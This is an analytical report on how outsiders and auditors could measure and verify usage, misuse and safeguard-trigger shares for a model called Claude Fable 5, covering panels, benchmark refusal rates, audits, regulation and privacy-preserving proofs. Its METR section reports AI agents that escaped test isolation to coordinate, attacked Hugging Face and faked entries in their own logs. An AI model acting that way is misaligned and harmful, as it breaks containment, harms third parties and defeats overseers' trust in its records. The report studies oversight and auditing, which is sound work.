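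The researchers corrected for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which uses survey answers to estimate how likely each person is to donate their logs and adjusts the results accordingly. They could do this because the people who kept their logs private had still filled in the survey. A criminal who uses Claude to write ransomware will probably neither donate logs nor fill in a survey, so the correction would miss them.

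If attackers are less willing than ordinary users to donate their chats, an estimate of the misuse share can be far too low. Suppose that 0.2% of a service's users are attackers, and that 2% of ordinary users but only 0.1% of attackers would donate. Attackers then make up about 0.01% of donors, a twentieth of their true share. A study with 1,252 donors would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of including even one attacker. Donated chats are therefore much better suited to estimating a topic share than a misuse share.

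### Panels, public logs and routers

Paid panels can follow the same people for months. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States whom the data company Measure Protocol paid to share their chats. The histories contain more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025.

Wang and colleagues split long sessions wherever the topic seemed to change, which produced about 395,000 conversations. Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 of these as finance, health or other, and the team trained a classifier on the labels. The final datasets had about 43,100 finance and 41,500 health conversations, or 11% and 10.5% of the total. These percentages only approximate the topic shares, because the researchers dropped some conversations that didn't suit their analysis.

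The same procedure could produce a share for cybersecurity, but if 1% of conversations concerned it, a random sample of 4,000 would include only about 40 examples to train on. Splitting sessions also changes the unit being counted, since a password question in the middle of a long session about an online shop might become its own conversation.

Panel members choose to sell their data, and they may avoid sharing work that belongs to an employer. A panel like this one would probably miss much professional security work, because many security staff have promised their clients confidentiality.

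Public chat logs are easier to get. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain roughly a million conversations that anyone can analyse. But as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out, the users in both datasets chose to chat through a non-standard interface, which skews the data towards technical people. Cybersecurity's share of these conversations is therefore probably higher than its share of ordinary use. Both datasets also predate Fable, so they contain no record of its safeguards.

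Model routers pass a customer's requests to models from several developers. A router company could count refusals across developers and see which model a customer tried next. This would help measure displacement, which a single developer can't see. However, routers mostly serve programmers and businesses that have chosen to switch between models. Their traffic excludes people who use Claude's own apps and may overrepresent customers who leave Claude because of its safeguards.

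### Fallback notices as data

Outsiders can estimate a trigger share more easily than a topic share, because Anthropic tells users of its apps about each fallback. A panel could therefore count fallbacks without anyone reading a conversation.

Participants could install a browser extension that records only how many Fable sessions they have and how many include a notice. The Character.AI researchers used an extension that processed chat logs on the participant's own device, so this is technically realistic. People might also be more willing to do this than to hand over their whole history, especially if they do confidential security work.

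The extension would need to record blocks that pause a conversation as well as those that switch models. It would also miss some products. In the code editor Cursor, a request rerouted to Opus still shows as Fable 5, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*. Users can see the switch only in their usage or billing breakdown.

Programmers can log more detail through the API, where a refusal usually includes its category. The UK AI Security Institute's guide *Fallbacks* explains that its testing software, Inspect, records which model produced each answer. Inspect's automatic fallbacks work only through Anthropic's own API, not through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

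None of this works for a hidden safeguard, such as Fable 5's original limits on frontier model development. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must have been far above Anthropic's figure of 0.03%. A panel could not have settled the dispute by counting notices, at least until Anthropic made the safeguard visible.

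### How many sessions a panel needs

For a random sample of independent sessions, the number needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is:

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a share of 5% and a margin of half a percentage point, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005², or about 7,300. Estimating the share of rarer events with the same relative precision requires far larger samples.

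| True share | Margin | Observations needed | Expected triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 7,300 | 365 |
| 0.03% | 0.01 points | 115,000 | 35 |
| 0.03% | 0.003 points | 1.28 million | 384 |

Even with 115,000 observations, the margin of error for the 0.03% share is a third of the share. Reducing it to a tenth of the share, as in the first row, takes well over a million observations.

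Because the 0.03% is a share of traffic, a panel would have to count requests instead of sessions. Fewer than 0.1% of organisations are affected, so a random panel of 1,000 would include less than one affected organisation on average. The panel might find no triggers, or all its triggers might come from one organisation.

Several sessions from one person provide less information about the share than the same number from different people, because a person's sessions resemble each other. Someone who tests networks for a living may trigger the classifier every day, while a novelist may never trigger it. After a few sessions from each of them, more sessions from the same two people add little information about everyone else.

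Survey researchers measure this with the design effect, the factor by which the required sample grows. If each person contributes *m* sessions, it is:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same person. It is 0 if a person's sessions are no more alike than sessions from different people, and 1 if either all of a person's sessions trigger or none do. With 20 sessions per person and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the panel needs about 21,200 sessions from 1,060 people instead of 7,300 sessions from 365.

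Collecting more sessions from each person soon adds little precision. If the correlation between one person's sessions (ρ) is 0.1, even an unlimited number of them gives no more precision than 10 independent sessions. The 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan came from 1,252 people, so at that ρ they would be equivalent to fewer than 12,520 independent conversations.

To account for this, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella drew thousands of new samples of people from their data, keeping each person's conversations together, and measured how much the results varied. Of the 21 demographic differences that looked reliable by this method, only four still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

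A large panel can still have the wrong mix of users. Suppose triggers occur in 12% of the panel's coding sessions and 2% of its other sessions. If half of its sessions are coding, its overall share is 7%. If coding makes up a fifth of all Fable sessions, the true share is 4%. Researchers can correct for this if Anthropic publishes the real proportion of coding sessions. Without it, a result of 7% wouldn't show that the launch figure of under 5% was wrong.

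### Why GPQA Diamond set off so many refusals

Outside testers have already counted many fallbacks, though on exam questions and set tasks rather than people's own requests. In June 2026, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 two scores on the science test GPQA Diamond, 55.56% with refusals counted as failures and 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company let Opus 4.8 step in because Fable had refused so many biology and cybersecurity requests.

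The two scores are enough to estimate the share of questions Fable refused. They differ by 37.62 percentage points, which is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. Opus scored 92.42% on the whole test, according to Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*. If it was equally accurate on the questions Fable refused, the refusal rate was 37.62 / 92.42, or about 41%.

The result barely depends on that assumption. If Opus answered every refused question correctly, the rate was 37.6%, which is the lowest possible value. It can't have been higher than 44.4%, because Fable answered 55.56% of the questions correctly by itself. Both limits assume that the two scores come from the same runs.

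This method is much less accurate on harder tests. In September, Vals AI published the scores and the number of fallbacks for Fable 5.1. On SRE Bench, counting tasks with a fallback as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. If tasks with and without a fallback had succeeded equally often, that drop would imply fallbacks on 53% of tasks. The actual figure was 74% (195 of 262), because tasks with a fallback succeeded much less often.

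The pass rates in *Agents' Last Exam* suggest that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%. Testers should therefore publish direct counts so that readers don't have to estimate the share from scores.

The high refusal rate on GPQA Diamond is compatible with the launch figure, because the test contains an unusual mix of requests. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), it has 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology, so more than half of the 198 are in fields that Fable's biology and chemistry classifier covers. If Fable refused about 80 questions and none were in physics, it refused roughly 70% of the chemistry and biology questions.

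Such questions are probably rare in ordinary use. If 2% of sessions contained one and the classifier blocked 70% of those, the blocked sessions would add only 1.4 percentage points to the trigger share.

Tests with other mixes of tasks gave very different fallback rates. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions.

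| Test | Model | Tasks with a refusal or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5 | 9% |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Fable 5 | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | About 41%, derived from scores |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 9% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 74% |

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens across the Index. The June figure counts tasks rather than tokens, and the Index may have changed in between, so we can't conclude from the two figures that fallbacks halved.

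### A fixed set of test requests

Testers could track how the classifiers change over time by sending the same public set of requests every week and recording which ones trigger a block. Any change in the results must come from Anthropic's system or from random variation, which testers can measure by sending each request several times.

A useful set of test requests would include some well inside the restricted areas, some well outside them and many near the boundary. For example, it could have 200 requests each on elementary biology, professional biology, routine debugging, searching for vulnerabilities and exploit development. If the August biology update worked as Anthropic described, blocks on elementary biology would have fallen sharply while those on exploit development stayed the same. Blocks on routine debugging should have risen with the stricter cyber classifier of 1 July.

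Short questions are cheap to test. Even in the categories where Anthropic charges for refusals, 1,000 refused questions of 400 tokens each would cost about $4 at Fable 5.1's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. Long tests cost much more. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 to run Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Testers should turn off API fallbacks. Otherwise, Anthropic may send a repeated request straight to the fallback model without Fable's classifiers checking it. Anthropic recognises the repeat from a hash, a short code that it calculates from the conversation's text.

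Agent tasks are harder to keep constant, because a block may depend on what the model finds along the way. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands. Testers therefore have to keep the wording of the request, the data files, the tools and the software around the model the same.

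Anthropic could also train its classifiers on a public set of requests, deliberately or by accident, and they would then do better on the test than in real use. Testers could keep a second set secret, but Anthropic would receive those requests as soon as anyone ran them. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts for 30 days. Anthropic has since offered zero retention to eligible customers, which may reduce this problem.

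The results can't measure real demand, because the testers decide how many requests of each kind to include. Doubling the number of exploit requests would raise the set's trigger share even if no attacker had ever used Fable.

A test set could, however, help explain a change in the trigger share when combined with a panel. If the panel's share fell from 4% to 2% while the test results stayed the same, the likely cause would be a change in Fable's users or their requests. If blocks on the test set also fell by half, the likely cause would be a looser classifier. The panel would need to be large enough to give a reliable result, and the test set would need to include the kinds of requests that trigger blocks in everyday use.

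## Independent audits of the developer's records

Panels and test requests miss the sessions that attackers would never disclose. The developer has those sessions in its records, so an outside auditor with access to the records could check a published usage share directly.

However, an auditor's approval can cover very different things. Suppose Anthropic announced that Fable's safeguards triggered in 4.5% of sessions in some month, and that an auditor had verified the figure. The auditor may have confirmed that the logs are complete, that any sample was random, that the labels follow the published definition, or that the arithmetic is right. A figure that fails any one of these checks can be badly wrong, even if it passes the other three.

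### How to test each claim

To detect sessions missing from the safety logs, an auditor needs to compare the logs with another record. Invoices can serve this purpose because API customers pay by the token. If a month's invoices cover 900 billion tokens and the safety logs cover only 810 billion, a tenth of the paid traffic is missing from the logs.

Chat app subscribers pay a flat fee, so billing records don't show how much they use the app. To check the logs, the auditor would open ordinary accounts and run test sessions on a known schedule, some harmless and some worded so that the classifier reliably blocks them. The fallback notice on the screen shows what the log should contain. If all 300 test sessions later appear in the logs, the rule of three suggests that the logs miss at most about 1% of similar sessions.

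The blocked sessions need a separate check, because losing them would lower the published share. If the logging system dropped a tenth of all blocked sessions, the chance that 100 planted ones would all appear in the logs would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Each product also needs its own test sessions, since a session in the Claude app doesn't test the logs for Amazon Bedrock. Someone senior at the developer would have to approve the plan, or the blocked requests could get the test accounts banned. The staff who run the logs shouldn't know which accounts are used for the test.

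A developer can count triggers in every session, but it usually has to estimate a topic share or misuse share from a sample. It could then draw several samples and publish the most flattering result. If the true share is 5%, the lowest estimate from 20 random samples of 2,000 sessions each will typically be about 4.1%. To prevent this, the developer fixes the list of all sessions before the auditor supplies the random number that determines the selection. The auditor can also compare the sample with known totals. If coding makes up 40% of all sessions, a random sample of 2,000 should nearly always contain between 38% and 42% coding sessions.

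Outside experts test the labels by relabeling some of the sessions from the text and the published definition, without seeing the classifier's result or the developer's label. The auditor mixes flagged and unflagged sessions so that the experts can't guess which are which. For a trigger share, the auditor should also rerun the saved version of the classifier on the stored text to check that it fires where the log shows it fired.

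The auditor checks the arithmetic by recalculating the share from the session records with its own code. Suppose 103,500 of 2.3 million sessions were flagged, which is 4.5%. If the developer's code counts every reconnection after a dropped connection as a new session, the total might rise to 2.9 million and the share fall to 3.6%.

### Meta's prevalence figure

Social media companies have more experience with such audits. Since 2018, Meta has published a regular report on rule-breaking content on its platforms. The report's main measure, prevalence, is the estimated share of content views that show violating material. A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% for adult nudity means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views showed content that broke the nudity rules.

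According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), the company draws random or stratified samples of views. At least two people label each view, and a third breaks ties. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta reports only an upper limit, for example "at most 0.05%".

Prevalence resembles a misuse share because it estimates how much harmful material people still see after Meta enforces its rules. Meta also reports how many pieces of content it acted on and how many it later restored. The number acted on is closer to a count of triggers.

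| October to December 2021 | Prevalence | Pieces acted on | Pieces restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 293,000 |
| Bullying and harassment, Facebook | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 363,900 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.03–0.04% | 25.2 million | 6,100 |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.01–0.02% | 5.5 million | 2.5 million |

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable came with no counterpart to Meta's prevalence or restoration figures.

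### What EY examined

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to check these numbers because it didn't believe it should "grade our own homework" (*Community Standards Enforcement Report Q1 2022*, 2022). According to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), the company promised an assessment in August 2020, chose EY that November, and didn't publish the result until May 2022. EY's testing alone ran from October 2021 to March 2022, longer than Anthropic took to release three versions of Fable.

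EY examined whether Meta had effective internal controls over preparing the report at the end of 2021, and whether it had calculated that year's fourth-quarter figures according to its own criteria. It concluded that Meta's statements on both were fair "in all material respects". This is good evidence that the arithmetic was correct, and the finding on controls gives some support to the claim that the records were complete.

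EY gave no opinion on the labels or on the appendix that describes the sampling and the two-reviewer rule. It said it had not examined Meta's policies or how the company identified and labelled violating content. It also warned that "different but acceptable measurement techniques can result in materially different measurements".

The Instagram row in the table shows why the labels matter. Meta restored nearly half as many pieces of violent and graphic content as it acted on that quarter. Some of the restored pieces may date from an earlier quarter, and the report doesn't explain the restorations. But if many of them corrected mistakes, a large part of the 5.5 million was wrong, and EY could still correctly certify that Meta had added it up properly.

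Coverage is another weak point. Meta sampled parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views. If prevalence was 0.03% in those parts and ten times higher in a remaining 10% of views, the overall figure would be 0.057%, almost double the sampled one.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish transparency reports and pay for an independent audit every year. The reports must describe how the service uses automated moderation and include indicators of its accuracy and error rate. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a standard template that breaks figures down by type of content, country and calendar month, and includes the proportion of decisions that were fully or partly automated.

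The audits found errors in figures that companies were legally required to publish. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the 19 reports from the first round, published in 2024. The online fashion retailer Zalando had published numbers that its auditors couldn't reproduce by applying the company's own method to its internal data. X had left out the error rates of its automated systems. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its report, so its auditors couldn't reach a conclusion.

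Auditors can examine a company's processes, such as approval steps and quality checks, or test a sample of the results. Zornetta found that auditors mostly tested results. Such tests can catch a wrong number, as they did at Zalando, but they provide weaker evidence than process checks do that next year's numbers will be right.

Few auditors compared the transparency reports with the Commission's public database, to which platforms must send a statement of reasons for individual moderation decisions. Zornetta notes that X reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but the database had no matching entries. X's auditors nevertheless found that the company had met its duty to submit these statements.

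The database also lets outsiders run such comparisons without the company's permission. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) checks whether Instagram's figures agree within a single report, across its reports and database entries, and from one period to the next. AI developers publish no similar record of each block. Even a list of each block's time, product and category would let anyone recount a trigger share, though not judge whether the blocks were right.

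KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative opinions on the basic reporting duty fell from 31% in the first round to 22% in the second. Some reports still omitted accuracy and error rates or didn't match the company's internal data. KPMG is an audit firm and so has an interest in the system's success, but these findings are unflattering. The third round has just come out, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand".

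Auditors also often have to use the company's own standard. Platforms must send their decisions to the database "without undue delay", which the Commission has not defined precisely. YouTube's auditors used the platform's benchmark of four days and found that 14% of its statements were late. YouTube might have passed with a benchmark of two weeks. An auditor of an AI usage share would similarly depend on the developer's definition of a session.

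### What the law requires of AI developers

The main laws written for frontier AI don't require developers to disclose usage shares. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to publish how often people ask for dangerous help or to let an auditor see their usage records.

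The closest duty in SB 53 is a ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. An invented trigger share for biological weapons might well violate this ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a figure for how rarely safeguards inconvenience users. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

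New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A single serious attack could therefore trigger a report under either law, but a steady rise in the misuse share would not.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to monitoring their models after release and giving independent evaluators access to test the models, but not to read users' conversations. Under the AI Act itself, the Commission can request information it needs to check a developer's compliance. This could include usage data, but the data would inform the regulator rather than the public.

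The DSA may come closer than any of these. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT will then need a yearly audit. If the Commission treats blocking a prompt as content moderation, OpenAI may have to publish an error rate for the classifiers involved.

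ChatGPT's blocks will probably not appear in the database of decisions. Search engines have lighter duties than platforms, and in the first round of audits, auditors treated the database as not applicable to Bing and Google Search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises ChatGPT.

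### Thirty days of records

An audit also needs records that still exist. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform. Anthropic introduced the rule to catch misuse spread over many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, but an auditor could also use the stored text to relabel sessions or rerun a classifier.

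After 30 days, however, Anthropic automatically deletes the text unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A late audit would therefore examine a skewed sample. Suppose 4,500 of 100,000 sessions in June were flagged, and Anthropic kept 500 of those for investigation. If an auditor arrived in September, only those 500 would remain, and the auditor could not check whether the classifier had missed anything in the 95,500 sessions it didn't flag.

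The yearly audits under the DSA are too slow to check records that are deleted after 30 days. EY finished its second audit of Google, covering June 2024 to May 2025, on 27 August 2025. If Google had kept its records for only 30 days, the oldest text left on that day would have been from 28 July, about two months after the audited period ended.

Auditors probably can no longer verify the launch figure of under 5%. It describes use from before the rule took effect, and Anthropic has presumably deleted most of the conversations behind it. The company may still have the classifiers' labels, which would let auditors check the arithmetic but not whether the labels were correct.

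An auditor could solve the timing problem by drawing a sample every week and having experts label it before the text expires. Anthropic's privacy rules would probably have to change first. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled path, for example when automated systems have flagged something. For an audit, people would also have to read unflagged sessions. Anthropic already records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter, and customers could use such a log to check what the auditor had read.

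An auditor would still be unable to see some traffic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes zero retention on Fable as a temporary step towards Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but under that system an auditor might have to negotiate with each bank separately. The auditor could still report a share for the traffic it could see and state how much traffic it could not see.

### METR's access to OpenAI's records

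In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test that should have kept them apart, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave outside researchers unusual access to its records. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes.

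The investigators faced some of the same problems as an auditor, although they did not measure a usage share and the records came from OpenAI's own tests, so customers' privacy was not at stake. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Investigators could learn little from such a selection about agents that never joined the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for any agent that used the main message board.

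METR then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The test worked because OpenAI's systems had stored the messages and the transcripts separately. An auditor would use invoices in the same way to check whether the developer's records were complete.

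The investigation also found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But if agents can alter their own logs, an auditor needs a copy that the agents can't access.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Blind relabelling of long coding sessions would be difficult for the same reason, because no expert can read them from beginning to end.

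### Independence, cost and secrecy

OpenAI did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. METR states that the report discloses every redaction that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it considered whether harsh findings would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions on wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

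A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive conditions and called for "NTSB-level access". The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, doesn't need an airline's invitation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has urged companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

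Auditors still face pressure when the law requires an audit, because under the DSA the company chooses and pays them. The law bans conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform. But DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X was the only company to receive negative opinions on its handling of systemic risks in the first round, and X replaced that auditor for the second. KPMG found that the new auditor gave a negative overall opinion but no negative opinions on individual duties. X may have fixed its problems, but having a regulator choose the auditor would be safer.

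There are also few suitable firms. Large accounting firms use AI models themselves, and Anthropic lists KPMG among the companies it consulted on the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. That doesn't disqualify KPMG, but a firm that helped shape a monitoring system would be a poor choice to audit it.

Expert labour would be a major cost. Labelling the 11,000 sessions in the earlier example of two-phase sampling would take about 1,830 hours if two security experts each spent five minutes on every session. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $275,000, and finishing within a month would take 11 or 12 people working full time. A large developer can afford this once or twice a year, though probably not after every change to a classifier. Checking only that the logs are complete and the arithmetic is correct would cost far less, and outsiders currently can't do even that.

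Developers reasonably worry that published details could help attackers. If an audit report showed that a classifier misses 30% of requests to analyse compiled programs but only 2% of requests for ransomware, attackers would know where to try first. The wording of test requests that the classifier missed would be even more useful to them.

This is a good reason to keep some findings confidential, but not the basic ones. Publishing the unit, the period, the products covered and the overall share with its margin of error would barely help attackers, who can already learn more by sending requests and watching for the fallback notice. The auditor could give the detailed error rates to the developer and a regulator, and publish them once the developer has replaced the classifier.

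Someone other than the developer should decide which details are too dangerous to publish, because companies have other reasons to keep information private. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing its intellectual property. If a developer could remove error rates from an audit on the same grounds, readers could not tell whether it was protecting the public or its reputation.

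## Proving a published share while keeping conversations private

Checking a usage share by reading conversations exposes private ones to an auditor, whom the public then has to trust. Cryptography and secure hardware could let a developer prove a count publicly without revealing the conversations. None of the published shares for sensitive use came with such a proof, but Google has already built most of the parts needed for one for other purposes.

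### Why redacted logs and summaries leak

Releasing logs with the personal details removed, though simpler, would still expose some users and lead to others being mislabeled. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had an open-weight model guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, and it misclassified half of the women as men.

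Developers can instead publish short summaries of similar conversations, as Anthropic does with Clio, but these can also leak private details if they quote users. Mehta (2026) measured this in *CanaryBench* by planting 1,835 fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable details, called canaries, in 3,000 artificial conversations. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each one by quoting examples from it. Canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96.2%). Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked, because each summary quoted just a few conversations.

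Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything in the summaries that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. After that, no canaries leaked. However, the filter included patterns for the canaries themselves, which weakens the evidence for the fix, and Mehta warns that such filters miss paraphrased details. The fix also removed 22 of the 54 clusters. Mehta didn't test the two measures separately, so the filter alone might have been enough. The leak rates don't carry over to Clio, which doesn't quote users.

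Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. An attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It later reported that outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that these tests didn't rule out their kind of attack, and that only formal privacy guarantees would be enough.

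### From a sealed log to a noisy total

A usage share is a single number, which makes it easier to prove without revealing conversations. For example, a developer might want to prove what share of a month's million sessions concerned cybersecurity.

The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its log. A hash function turns each session record into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the record gives a completely different fingerprint. Before hashing, the developer adds a random value to each record so that nobody can recognise a common message such as "hello" by its fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one fingerprint is left.

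This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. The root is typically 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the conversations, but the developer can't change, add or remove a session without changing the root. With a million sessions, the tree has 20 levels, so the developer can prove that a particular session is in the log by revealing just 20 other fingerprints.

Next, the developer loads the log and a classifier into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. The processor signs an attestation, a statement containing a fingerprint of the loaded program. Outsiders can build the program from its published source code and check that the fingerprints match. The program recalculates the root from the log, stops if it differs from the published one, and otherwise classifies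 every session.

Before releasing the total, the program adds random noise to hide whether any one session was flagged. The noise has to come from inside the TEE. A developer that could choose the noise, or run the program twenty times and keep one result, could publish the most flattering total. It could also average the twenty results to cancel out most of the noise that protects users.

Developers may not want to publish their safety classifiers, because attackers could use them to practise evading detection. A developer could publish only a classifier's fingerprint, which would show that the same classifier ran in June and September without revealing what it flags. To measure the share of conversations on a topic, the developer could instead use a public model with a published question.

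Anthropic's cyber safeguards are harder to rerun because their probe reads Fable's internal activations, so Fable would have to run inside the TEE. Counting the classifier results already in the log would take much less computation, but the attestation would then prove only that the program had counted them correctly.

### What Google has built

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses a similar design to learn what people record with Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones. If users have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", their phones may upload some transcripts. The phone encrypts each transcript and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it. A key service inside a TEE gives the decryption key only to those programs. Inside the protected hardware, a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts the transcripts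 into topics, and only noisy totals for each topic leave that hardware.

Outsiders can inspect the source code of the key service and the processing programs, rebuild the software, and compare its fingerprint with an entry in a public, tamper-resistant log. A phone uploads data only if both the key service and the policy are in that log, so Google can't publish one policy and send phones a different one.

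These checks let outsiders verify that the totals are private, but not what the totals mean. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the policy fixes the noise settings but not how each transcript is processed before the count, including the model's prompt. Google can therefore change what it asks the model without changing the policy.

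That is reasonable for product research, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. But a developer that wanted to report a low cybersecurity share could ask a narrower question under the same policy. To prevent this, the policy would also have to fix the model, the prompt and the threshold, which seems feasible since it already fixes the programs and their privacy settings.

The hardware also has limits. Cheu and colleagues assume the chip maker and service provider don't collude, and they acknowledge that program timing, the length of encrypted data and memory access patterns could leak information. In 2025, Google ran the 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors and was still working on support for graphics chips and models with over 20 billion parameters.

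A chatbot developer's servers need the text to answer the user, so a TEE used only for counting wouldn't hide conversations from the developer. The chatbot would have to run inside a TEE too. Anthropic has described this idea, which it calls confidential inference, but only as an early research sketch. A TEE for counting could be more useful under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where the conversations stay in the customer's cloud account. A bank, for example, could run the attested counting program there and send Anthropic only a noisy total.

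### How much noise a small count can take

An exact total can reveal something about one person. If a developer reports 301 flagged sessions, then corrects this to 300 after a customer deletes one session, anyone who knows about the deletion learns that the session was flagged.

Differential privacy limits what such comparisons can reveal. A randomised calculation *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*:

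Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for results that break the limit. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.04, including a particular conversation can make any published result at most about 4% more likely. If ε is 1 instead, including the conversation can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely.

The Laplace mechanism gives this protection with δ = 0. When one record can change a count by at most 1, it adds a random number *z* with this probability density:

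(ε/2) · e^(−ε|*z*|)

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 35 conversations for ε = 0.04, and is within about 75 conversations of zero 95% of the time. These numbers don't depend on the size of the dataset, so the relative error in a share is larger when there are fewer cases to count.

| Conversations | Flagged | True share | Published share, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.03% | Below zero to 0.105% |
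| 1 million | 300 | 0.03% | 0.0225% to 0.0375% |
| 100 million | 30,000 | 0.03% | 0.0299% to 0.0301% |

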